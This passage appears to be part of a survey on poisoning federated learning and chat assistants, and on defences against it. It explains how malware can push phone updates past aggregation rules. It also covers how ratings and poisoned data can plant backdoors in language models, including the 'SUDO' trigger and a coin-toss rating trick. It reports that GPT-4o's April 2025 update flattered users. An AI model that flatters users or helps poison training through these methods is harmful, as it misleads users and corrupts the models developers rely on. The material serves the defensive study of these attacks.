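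Dao and colleagues had already questioned the split trigger in 2025. They tested it against the complete trigger, making 10% of clients malicious in both cases and letting the server choose clients at random. On photographs, with 100 clients, the split trigger worked 37.8% of the time and the complete one 58.2%. On handwritten characters, with 3,550 clients, the split trigger worked 0.2% of the time and the complete one 65.2%. Earlier researchers had made the server select all the attackers together, which an attacker on real phones couldn't arrange.

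The amount of training may explain part of that large gap on handwriting. Lian and colleagues found that on small image models, a split trigger often failed when malicious clients went through their data only twice per round, but caught up when they went through it four or six times. The evidence suggests that an attacker with a fixed budget would gain more from getting more phones into the training than from finding a better way to split the trigger.

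### Attackers that don't communicate

Coordinating all those phones is also difficult. Mouri and colleagues point out that earlier attacks on robust rules typically required about 20% of clients, which would be 200,000 phones in a system with a million. The phones would have to exchange information in every round, usually through a central server controlled by the attacker. Firewalls might detect the traffic, phones join and leave unpredictably, and losing the central server could end the attack.

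Simulating phones in emulators avoids compromising real ones, but the fakes then have to pass the company's checks. Mouri and colleagues propose malware that infects real phones and never communicates while it is preparing its updates. Their attack, XFED, is untargeted and works on each phone separately:

1. The phone computes an honest update from its owner's data.
2. The malware takes a harmful direction that the attacker fixed in advance.
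3. It estimates how far it can push the update in that direction without standing out. It bases the estimate on the sequence of global models that the phone has received.
4. It adds the push to the honest update and sends the result.

The third step is possible because the server sends the global model to every participating phone. The malware can compare successive versions to measure how far the combined updates moved the model, then choose a plausible size for its own update without access to anyone else's. This also doesn't require knowing which aggregation rule the server uses.

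In tests on six datasets, XFED got past eight defences and did more damage than six earlier attacks. It did this without any communication between the compromised phones, which weakens the argument that attacks on robust rules are impractical because attackers can't keep thousands of phones in contact. Defences that look for such communication would find none. A server with its own trusted data could resist the attack better, but Mouri and colleagues object that holding such data conflicts with the purpose of federated learning.

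The phones still follow a common plan, because one attacker wrote the malware and chose the direction beforehand. With XFED, the phones no longer need to stay in contact, but the attacker still has to infect them. Mouri and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on Gboard in which malware spreads through malicious apps or a compromised supplier, detects when a phone is taking part in training, takes control of the operating system and alters the update before the phone sends it. The malware would have to get past Android's separation between apps and leave the phone able to pass attestation. The scenario also assumes the older form of federated learning, in which phones compute the updates.

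## Can users' chats and ratings poison an assistant?

Experiments suggest that users' chats and ratings can poison an assistant, but researchers have shown this on models they trained themselves, not on an assistant in public use. The company trains the assistant on its own computers, so an attacker cannot forge a model update. The attacker can only supply conversations and rate each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the company decides which of these to train on.

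### What the companies collect

OpenAI may train its models on what people type into ChatGPT unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. *What if I want to keep my history on*, also from OpenAI, says this sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans and off by default for business customers. The material can include prompts, the model's replies, images and files.

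In 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents this as a choice that people make at sign-up or in a pop-up window. But according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025), Anthropic previously trained on chats only if users had turned the setting on, and now it may do so unless they turn it off.

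Google's assistant, Gemini, has a user-controlled setting named Keep Activity. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, while the setting is on, Google uses saved chats to train its generative models, among other purposes.

At all three companies, a rating can override these settings. If someone who has opted out gives a ChatGPT reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores a rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Google collects the feedback and up to the last 24 hours of the user's chats.

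Opting out protects privacy but slightly helps an attacker, who will stay opted in. If half the honest users opt out, the attacker's share of the remaining conversations almost doubles.

The filtering that the companies describe to users also mostly protects privacy. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes tools that remove or obscure sensitive data. Neither measure would catch a false claim about a bank or a dishonest thumbs-up. Google's human reviewers assess whether replies are inaccurate or harmful, so they might notice a poisoned conversation, but they read only some conversations.

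These explanations don't cover how the companies detect coordinated ratings, how many ratings enter a training run or how much each one counts. The companies may have good checks that they keep secret, as Google did with parts of Gmail's spam filter. Anthropic unlinks chats from user IDs before using them, so unless it looks for suspicious accounts first, it would struggle to tell that 500 unusual ratings came from one person.

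### From a rating to a changed model

The standard way to train an assistant on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, divide it into four stages:

1. The developer takes a model trained on general text and trains it further on example conversations, so that it answers like a chat partner.
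2. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score.
4. The assistant writes new answers and the reward model scores them. The training program then adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A false rating enters at the second stage, when the attacker picks the worse answer. To see what it does to the reward model, let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the scores of two answers. The reward model's predicted probability that a person will choose A is

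$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choice more probable. If A's score is one point higher, the formula gives 73%. When someone picks A, the training step widens the gap in proportion to the remaining 27%. When someone picks B, it narrows the gap in proportion to 73%. An unexpected choice therefore moves the scores 2.7 times as far as an expected one.

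Honest people who compare the same answers will counteract the false choices. If 10% of raters lie, the gap between the two scores tends towards $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.2 points in A's favour, so the better answer still wins easily. But on a subject only the attacker asks about, there are no honest choices to counteract the false ones.

The attacker still has to affect the assistant itself, whose new answers in the fourth stage the attacker neither sees nor rates. The training program at that stage maximises

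$$\mathbb{E}[r(p, x)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r(p,x)$ is the score for answer $x$ to prompt $p$. The second term measures how far the assistant $\pi$ has moved from the first-stage model $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. A false preference has to raise the score enough to outweigh this penalty.

A thumbs-up rates a single answer, but some newer methods can learn without a pair of answers to compare. KTO, for example, uses no reward model and trains the assistant to make upvoted answers more likely and downvoted answers less likely. A related method, DPO, does the same with pairs of answers.

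### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ordinary users' ratings have probably already changed how a public assistant behaves, without any attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

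OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, but none of them specifically measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The trial was unlikely to expose the flattery because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to cause it.

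The fault was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This is better evidence than Tay, because nobody has established that Tay's parameters changed. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the same update also changed how the model handled memory and recent information. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

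The ratings also came from many people who tended to have the same preference. An attacker with a few thousand accounts could hardly make an assistant more flattering to everyone, but might have more success changing its answers on a narrow subject, where few other people rate them.

### A backdoor through preference data

Rando and Tramèr tested a narrow attack of this kind in 2023. They imagined a malicious annotator, one of the people a developer pays to write prompts and compare answers. The annotator writes harmful requests, adds the trigger word "SUDO" to the end of each and always picks the more harmful answer. The attack is meant to produce an assistant that refuses harmful requests as usual but complies with any that contain the trigger.

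The researchers simulated the annotator by altering part of a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. They trained the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. Before the attack, the smaller version scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. After the researchers poisoned 212 comparisons, or 0.5%, that figure fell to about 43% for prompts with the trigger. It didn't fall for ordinary prompts, so a routine test of the reward model would have shown nothing wrong.

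The assistant was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when the annotator poisoned about 5% of the comparisons (more than 2,000). Poisoning 3% was enough if the developer ran the fourth stage twice, or if the annotator poisoned only requests about one topic, such as murder. In the single-topic case, the trigger had little effect on other topics.

Rando and Tramèr concluded that this form of training is surprisingly robust, since 5% would probably be impractical for a real attacker. Even that result assumed that nobody checked the annotator's choices and that the developer reused the annotator's prompts in the fourth stage, both of which favour the attacker. Without that reuse, the assistant would probably never have encountered the trigger while learning from the reward model.

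### False ratings from an ordinary user

A user who wants an assistant to repeat a falsehood needs a false answer to upvote, but the assistant writes the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to get one. The user tells the assistant to toss a coin and reply with a false statement for heads or a true one for tails, then gives a thumbs-up if the statement is false and a thumbs-down if it is true.

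The coin toss gives the false statement a probability of roughly one half, which leaves plenty of room for training to raise it. If the user ordered the assistant to repeat the falsehood, the assistant would produce it almost every time, and a thumbs-up could hardly make it more likely. A keyboard model learns less and less from the same typed sentence for the same reason. The researchers tried the coin-toss instruction on GPT-5, which produced the false version in 43% of 150 attempts, but they did not train GPT-5 on the results.

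In a stronger version of the attack, the user adds the target question after the instruction. One target question was "What is a wag?", about an African animal the researchers had invented. Adding the question helps connect the upvoted statement with what other people will later ask.

Hillel and colleagues then trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers. The simulated attacker supplied 200 of them, and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for honest users. The researchers tested the model without the coin instruction, first by asking it to choose between a true and a false option and then by letting it answer freely:

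| Target | False option chosen before | False option chosen after | Effect on free answers |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Invented animal | 5% | 65% | none |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | none |
| Insecure program code | not reported | 53% | insecure in 60% of answers |

A multiple-choice question shows the model the false claim and tests whether the model will select it. That matters less to most users than whether the model will produce the claim unprompted. When asked open-ended questions about the invented animal and the financial news, the model kept giving its original answers even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were false. When 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were false, it gave false answers 16% of the time.

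To make the model write unsafe program code, the attacker upvoted code that contacts a website without checking that the site is genuine, which lets a third party intercept the data. The model could already write both the safe and the unsafe version, so the ratings only had to change which one it used by default. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is easier than using a new claim to override what a model has learned.

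The coin instruction itself may have limited the attack's effect on free answers. When the researchers put false answers to the plain questions directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do, the model repeated the falsehoods in 93% of its free answers. Ratings can therefore teach a model new claims. The hard part for a user is getting the assistant to write the false answer in a natural context, where a thumbs-up would have more effect on later conversations.

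The training method also made a large difference. With DPO instead of KTO, the researchers report effects of 11% in multiple choice and 5% in free answers. These effects are much weaker than the earlier ones, although the researchers call them comparable.

Adding honest ratings barely weakened the attack. With 100 false ratings and 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the false ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ratings on unrelated subjects hardly affect that direction.

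An attacker could easily submit this few ratings. If each of 200 ratings needed a separate account, verifying the accounts would cost about $52 at the average US price. But in the experiment, the honest ratings came from a general collection that did not correct the specific falsehood. On a real service, many people ask about the stock market, and some would downvote a false answer. A lie about a small company would get fewer downvotes. The researchers also could not test the safeguards of commercial services.

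### The 250-document result

The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. The researchers trained language models from scratch on general text, which happens before any training on conversations.

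The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

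For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed an attacker controlled 0.1% of the training text, which would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues also tested a later stage of training that more closely resembles training on chats. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned conversations again largely determined whether the backdoor worked, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's service for customising models.

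This seems to conflict with Rando and Tramèr, who thought the share of poisoned examples mattered more than the number. But they always poisoned part of the same fixed collection, so the number and the share rose together. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data, so their experiments separate the two better.

Souly and colleagues' results don't show that 250 chats could poison ChatGPT or Gemini. The researchers controlled the whole text of their poisoned documents, and in the later experiments they supplied both the requests and the answers, whereas a user writes only one side of a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic may train on that side too, so a user could paste a complete poisoned document into a prompt. But the companies don't explain whether their models learn to reproduce such text or only to reply to it. If they learn only to reply, the document would probably have much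 less effect.

An attack's difficulty also depends on the behaviour it plants. Gibberish is useful for research because it is easy to measure in a model that has not yet learned to chat, but a filter for low-quality text could remove long strings of random tokens. A plausible lie would be harder to filter but might need more examples. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours require more data.

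They also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the training that turns such a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

All 250 documents were also in the training data, whereas a company can choose which chats to use. Suppose it has a billion eligible conversations and trains on a million of them, picked at random. To get 250 poisoned conversations into the training set, an attacker would have to submit about 250,000, or 0.025% of the eligible conversations. If the number of eligible conversations doubled and the company still used a million, the attacker would need 500,000. The attacker's share of eligible conversations therefore matters, even if the effect on the model depends only on the number of poisoned examples it sees.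 An attacker who rated every poisoned conversation would need fewer if the company preferred conversations with ratings, because most people probably rate very few of their chats.

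## How can a company limit what a false contribution does?

A company that can't keep every attacker out can still reduce what each one achieves. It can combine updates in a way that gives extreme ones less effect, or reject contributions that break a rule, such as a limit on size. Neither approach requires the company to know which contributions are false.

Plain averaging does not limit what a false contribution does. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single participant can dictate the result of any weighted average unless its weight is zero. (A "Byzantine" participant is one that may send anything, through malice or a fault.) To give the attacker's phone a weight of zero, the server would first have to know which phone it was.

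Suppose an attacker uses the simplest form of the model replacement attack in a round of 100 phones. If the 99 honest phones each send +0.01 for one parameter and the attacker sends −100.99, the average is −1.

### Clipping

Clipping scales down any update larger than a fixed limit $C$ and leaves the others alone:

$$\Delta_i \leftarrow \Delta_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\right)$$

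With a limit of 0.05, the attacker's −100.99 becomes −0.05. The average is then (99 × 0.01 − 0.05) / 100 = 0.0094, close to the honest value of 0.01.

If the company caps the size of each phone's update at $C$, an attacker who controls a share $\alpha$ of the phones in a round can push the average by at most $\alpha C$. If the share is large, that is still enough to move a parameter the wrong way. For example, if 17 of 100 phones sent −0.05 and the other 83 sent an average of 0.01, the overall average would be −0.0002.

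Clipping updates to a size limit assumes that most honest updates are below the limit or only slightly above it. It needs little memory because the server can clip each update as it arrives, add it to a running total and delete it. The limit is hard to choose because a high one lets attackers change the model more, while a low one discards some useful information from honest updates.

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested several limits on the size of each client's update to a model that reads handwritten digits. The attacker controlled one of the 30 clients in every round and wanted the model to read certain people's sevens as ones. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a size below 2. A limit of 3 largely prevented the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, even though the attacker knew the limit and trained the malicious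 update to fit it. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own, but worked better with a little random noise added.

Clipping may protect text models less well than image models. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that clipping reduced a backdoor's success on small photographs from 90% to 26%. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still worked about 60% to 70% of the time after clipping. Clipping doesn't block backdoors that need only a small change to the model.

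### The median and the trimmed mean

The server can instead sort the values that the phones send for each parameter and use the middle one, the median. In the example, the median is 0.01, and it would be the same if the attacker had sent −1 or −1 billion.

To compute a trimmed mean, the server removes a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Removing one value from each end in the example also gives 0.01. The server must remove at least as many values from each end as there are malicious phones, so the company has to guess in advance how many phones are malicious. Both rules fail if attackers control half the phones.

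Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how accurate such rules can be. Suppose that $m$ phones each hold $n$ examples, and an attacker controls a share $\alpha$ of the phones. For a class of simple learning problems, they proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\left(\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

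The $1/\sqrt{m}$ term comes from chance and shrinks as more phones take part, while the attacker's $\alpha$ does not. With 6,500 phones, $1/\sqrt{m}$ is about 0.012, so an attacker with less than about 1.2% of the phones may add no more error than chance does. The 1.2% figure is rough because the formula omits constant factors.

The trimmed mean can come close to this limit. The median has an extra error on the order of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples on each phone, and adding phones does not reduce it. If each of 6,500 phones held 50 examples, this extra error would be about 11 times the error from chance, again ignoring constants. The values sent by phones that hold little data are often lopsided, so their median differs from their average.

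These results depend on Yin and colleagues' assumption that every honest participant's data comes from the same distribution, which isn't true of keyboard data.

Both rules also treat each parameter separately, which lets small errors accumulate. If attackers shift each of 2.4 million parameters by 0.001, the whole model moves by 0.001 × √2,400,000, or about 1.5. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) explains that, in the worst case, the error of these rules grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Other rules avoid this, as does clipping, because it limits the size of the whole update.

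### Krum

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ updates are malicious and proceeds as follows:

1. It measures the distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it finds the $n - f - 2$ others that are closest.
3. It adds up the squares of those distances to get a score.
4. It applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

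Step 2 prevents a trick that would work if the server simply chose the update closest to all the others. Suppose two of the 100 phones were malicious. One could send −100, which would drag the average of all the values to about −1. The other could send −1.0002, which matches that average, and the server would choose it. Under Krum, the distant −100 doesn't count towards any other update's score. The 98 honest phones' updates all have a score of zero, so the server chooses 0.01.

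Krum's guarantee requires more than $2f + 2$ phones and honest updates that vary little compared with the size of the change the model needs. Updates from phones that each hold only a few sentences, written by people with different habits, may vary too much.

The rule also wastes most of the data, because it uses one phone's update and throws away thousands. A variant called Multi-Krum repeats the selection and averages the chosen updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules without any attack, on small photographs of ten kinds of object. They divided the pictures unevenly among 1,000 clients:

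| Rule | Accuracy without an attack | What the server has to do |
|---|---:|---|
| Average | 86.6% | add up the updates |
| Clipping | 86.6% | measure each update, then add |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | sort the values for every parameter |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | compare every pair of updates |
| Median | 84.2% | sort the values for every parameter |
| Krum | 46.9% | compare every pair of updates |

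Krum nearly halved the model's accuracy even when there were no attackers. Clipping did not reduce accuracy without attackers, but the test used photographs, so it can't show whether the same would be true for typed text.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that rules that compare every pair of updates are impractical in large rounds. A round with 6,500 phones has about 21 million pairs, and comparing them across 2.4 million parameters takes around 50 trillion subtractions. A modern graphics processor could do that in seconds, so the arithmetic is no longer the main obstacle for a model as small as Gboard's. But the server would have to keep every phone's update until the end of the round, and Google has promised to combine updates immediately.

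### Comparison with trusted data

All these rules can fail if malicious phones are numerous enough to look normal. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, addressed this by giving the server a small set of examples that the company has collected and checked itself. In each round:

1. The server trains the global model on its own examples to get a trusted update, $\Delta_0$.
2. It measures how closely each phone's update $\Delta_i$ points in the same direction. The measure, called cosine similarity, is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction.
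3. It uses this number as the phone's trust score $s_i$, but replaces any negative score with zero.
4. It rescales every update to the size of the trusted one and takes an average weighted by trust:

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_i s_i \,\frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\, \Delta_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

If the trusted update in the example is +0.01, the attacker's update gets a score of zero because it points the opposite way. The average is then 0.01.

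A server using FLTrust can protect a model even when attackers control most of the clients. In tests, FLTrust with fewer than 100 trusted examples withstood attackers who controlled 40% to 60% of clients. The tests used five image datasets and one dataset of smartphone movement data, but no text.

The trusted examples must resemble what users produce. A hundred sentences from Google's staff would cover little of what people type in a language. Google's synthetic conversations could supply many more, but Google trains on users' typing to learn what such text lacks. An honest user's update that teaches the model new slang might point away from the update computed from the trusted examples and get no weight.

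An attacker can also mix the trusted direction with a harmful one. An update at 60 degrees to the trusted update still gets a score of 0.5. Cao and colleagues found that their rule withstood attacks designed against it, but these attacks were untargeted. A backdoor on one phrase might need only a much smaller harmful part in each update.

### Users who look like attackers

A server that removes unusual updates also removes honest updates from people whose typing is unusual. Suppose 30 of 100 phones belong to people who use a new word. Each of those phones sends +0.05 for a parameter that makes the word more likely. The other 70 send −0.001, because training on any other word slightly lowers this one's probability. If the server averages the updates, the result is 0.0143, and the model starts to learn the word. If it uses the median or Krum, the result is −0.001, and the model becomes slightly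 less likely to suggest the word.

A trimmed mean that removes ten values from each end gives 0.0118, which keeps most of the signal. But if only ten people used the word, the server would remove all of their values and the result would again be −0.001. The same rule would remove ten attackers trying to promote a word, and the numbers don't show which group is which.

*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites experiments by Touat and colleagues in which standard robust rules filtered out honest clients with rare data, particularly those from minority groups. For a keyboard model, these clients could be people who write in a dialect, mix two languages or discuss an uncommon subject. The model would learn little from their data, even though they kept contributing it.

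*FedPCA* (2025) explains why detecting attackers by their results has the same problem, because the model makes more mistakes on both rare and wrongly labelled data than on common data. A training method that gives more weight to clients with many errors helps people with rare data, but it also increases the influence of false labels. Adding a robust rule reduces the influence of both the false labels and the rare data. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) makes the related criticism that companies may never notice the harm if they measure only average accuracy.

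Clipping is gentler because every phone keeps some influence, but it can still affect people unequally. When the model predicts someone's words badly, their phone tends to compute a larger update. A limit of 5 halves an update of size 10 but leaves one of size 4 unchanged. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) suggests adapting the limit and the noise to how well the data represents each group. The company would then need to know which group each phone belonged to, and an attacker could claim to be in the group with the loosest limit.

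*A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) proposes personalisation. Each phone trains its own copy of the global model a little further on its owner's typing, so a dialect speaker gets suitable suggestions even if the global model has learned little dialect. Shejwalkar and colleagues caution that personalisation can't make up for a badly corrupted global model, so the company would still need to protect the global model's training.

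### Rules from 2026

Recent designs are meant to keep more of the unusual honest updates. EnCAgg (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) relies on a few phones that the company knows to be honest. The server reduces each update to two numbers that capture the largest differences between updates, then groups updates whose numbers are close. It decides what counts as close by using the distance between the updates from two of the known honest phones.

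Some points from honest users will lie outside the main group. To recover them, a small model generates artificial points along the group's edge, and the server groups all the points again. The isolated honest users' points may now connect to the main group through the artificial ones, while points much further away remain excluded. Zhang and colleagues report better results than earlier rules on two image collections and a third dataset, MIND.

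Their method assumes that malicious updates resemble one another more than honest ones do, and that the two groups are clearly separate. XFED, the attack that works without communication between phones, weakens that assumption by making only a limited change to each phone's honest update, so the malicious updates keep much of their natural variation. The known honest phones would also have to represent the full range of users. If they all belonged to Google employees in one city, the group might leave out people who write differently.

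Most of these rules compare updates from the same round, so they don't suit training in which the server applies each update as soon as it arrives. For that case, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAFL*, compare each phone with its own past. The server divides the change in the phone's update by the change in the global model since the phone last took part:

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert \Delta_{\text{new}} - \Delta_{\text{old}} \rVert}{\lVert \theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}} \rVert}$$

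An unusually high value means the phone's update changed much more than the model did, so the server discards the update. The server then estimates what the absent phones would have sent and takes the median of the real and estimated updates. The researchers tested this against ten attacks on five datasets and report that it worked even when a high proportion of clients were malicious.

SecureAFL suits a company that can recognise returning phones and store their updates. Google built its Gboard system to prevent both. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, the attestation token contains no device identifier, and the service discards the token and the phone's internet address before aggregation.

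It is hard to tell which of the new rules is best because researchers test them with different datasets, attacks and measures, as Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) find in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*. Few researchers test a language model with millions of users, and a rule that works on handwritten digits may fail on text.

### What differential privacy adds

Google introduced clipping, noise and participation limits into Gboard's training for privacy, but they restrict attackers too.

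Xu and colleagues describe a British English model with a clipping limit of 5. They chose the limit after estimating the median size of the phones' updates, so clipping would have reduced roughly half of all updates. This made the limit much tighter than the one that worked for Sun and colleagues. With 6,500 phones in a round, one phone could move the average by at most 5 / 6,500, or about 0.0008.

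For the same model, Google added random noise with a standard deviation of 35 to every parameter of the summed updates. One phone can shift the sum by at most 5 in any direction, a seventh of the noise's standard deviation, so the noise hides the phone's effect in a single round. Over many rounds, much of the noise cancels out, but an attacker's updates can all shift the model in the same direction.

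A timer on each phone limits how often the phone can take part in training. For the Spanish model, Google set the timer to 24 hours, and at least 313 rounds passed between any two contributions from the same phone. For the Brazilian Portuguese model, each phone could contribute to at most two rounds. However long an attacker kept 1,000 malicious phones charging, they could supply at most 2,000 of over 24 million contributions, or less than 0.01%.

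Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the tight limits and heavy noise needed to stop their backdoors also made their word predictor much less accurate on ordinary text. Google reduced this loss of accuracy by including more phones in each training round. Xu and colleagues compared rounds of 500 phones with rounds of 6,500 that had 13 times as much noise, and the models were about equally accurate. But larger rounds don't weaken an attacker who controls a fixed share of all phones, because 13 times as many malicious phones also enter each round.

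In the published algorithm, the phone does the clipping, and the timer also runs on the phone. An attacker who forges updates could skip both and replace the model, unless the server repeats the checks or attestation keeps the altered software out.

### Why the formal guarantee is weak

Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one malicious phone can change the likely results of training. Suppose honest training has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that suggests "fraud" after a certain politician's name. If $\varepsilon = 1$, adding one malicious phone can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in a million, whatever the phone sends within the rules.

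The guarantee covers one person at a time, so it has to be applied again for each extra phone. Let $D_0$ be the honest data and $D_k$ the same data plus everything from $k$ malicious phones. Adding them one by one gives

$$\Pr[M(D_k) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D_0) \in S] + \delta\left(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right)$$

The factor $e^{k\varepsilon}$ grows very quickly. With $\delta$ at one in ten billion, the highest chance that the guarantee permits is:

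| Malicious phones | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 10$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.00027% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.0007% | no limit |
| 5 | 0.015% | no limit |
| 10 | 2.2% | no limit |
| 14 | no limit | no limit |

"No limit" means that the formula gives a figure above 100%, which doesn't rule out any outcome. More precise calculations give tighter limits for small groups, but they would also give no limit for a thousand phones.

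In practice, fourteen phones could not control a Gboard model. The guarantee must cover every possible attack and every possible set of honest data, so it allows for far worse results than any likely case would produce. Practical protection comes from clipping and the number of honest phones, and only experiments can show how strong it is.

### Checking an update that nobody can read

Secure aggregation prevents the server from using most robust rules, because the server sees only the total of the updates and can't work out a median or the distance between two updates from it. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* describes this as a direct tension between privacy and robustness.

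Phones can still clip their updates, but the server can't check that they did. In Xu and colleagues' version, each phone clips its update before masking it. The masked numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, within a range just wide enough for the largest total that honest phones could produce. A dishonest phone can move the total for a parameter to any point in that range, which gives it as much influence as all the honest phones together.

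One compromise is to run secure aggregation in small groups and take the median of the groups' averages. The server then sees only these averages, and one malicious phone can spoil only one of them. But if 6,500 phones were split into 65 groups of 100 and 0.7% of the phones were malicious, about half the groups would contain at least one malicious phone. Smaller groups would withstand more malicious phones but hide each person's data less well.

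Cryptography offers a more complete answer. A phone can prove that its hidden number obeys a rule without revealing the number. Prio, a system that Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh introduced in 2017, does this with two or more servers that different organisations run. Suppose a phone reports 1 if its owner typed a new word and 0 if not, using arithmetic that wraps around at 101:

1. The phone splits its answer into random parts. For an answer of 1, these might be 37 and 65, which add up to 102 and so wrap around to 1.
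2. It sends one part to each server. Neither part reveals anything by itself.
3. It also sends each server part of a proof that its answer $x$ satisfies $x(x-1) = 0$. Only 0 and 1 do.
4. The servers exchange a few numbers to check the proof. They learn whether the equation holds, but not what $x$ is.
5. Each server adds up the parts from all the valid reports. The servers then combine their two totals to get the count.

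A phone that reported 50 would fail the check. The answers stay private as long as at least one server follows the procedure, but the count is reliable only if all of them do.

For a model update, the phone has to prove that the update as a whole is within the clipping limit $C$, meaning that the squares of its millions of hidden values add up to no more than $C^2$. Some of Prio's successors support proofs of this kind. Sun and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that existing range proofs could enforce clipping under secure aggregation, but that making them efficient enough was still a research problem.

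Such a proof guarantees that one phone has no more than one phone's influence, but it doesn't show whether the data is true. A phone still passes the check if it reports 1 for a word its owner never typed, or if it correctly computes an update from false sentences.

### Checks in trusted hardware

In Google's encrypted-upload system, the program in trusted hardware both computes and clips the updates, so an attacker who controls a phone can't skip the clipping. The program could also sort updates for a trimmed mean, compare them with a trusted set or look for thousands of identical sentences, if Google included those steps in the approved code.

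The hardware can prove which program ran but not that the examples were true. Attackers can learn the rules from the public log of approved programs and write sentences that satisfy those rules. A defence for this system therefore has to work even against an attacker who knows how the defence works. Sun and colleagues assumed such an attacker when they tested clipping.

Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding side channels in such hardware. A side channel is an indirect sign of what a processor is doing, such as how long an operation takes. Such a leak mainly threatens users' privacy and wouldn't by itself let a phone submit a larger update.

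### Limits on data and vocabulary

A company can also restrict the training data before phones compute their updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that the more wrongly labelled examples a phone trained on, the larger and more harmful its update became. Capping the number of examples per phone was therefore a highly effective defence against untargeted data poisoning, even with plain averaging of the updates. The average honest phone in their tests held 20 to 50 examples, and they thought a phone could process at most about 100 times that many.

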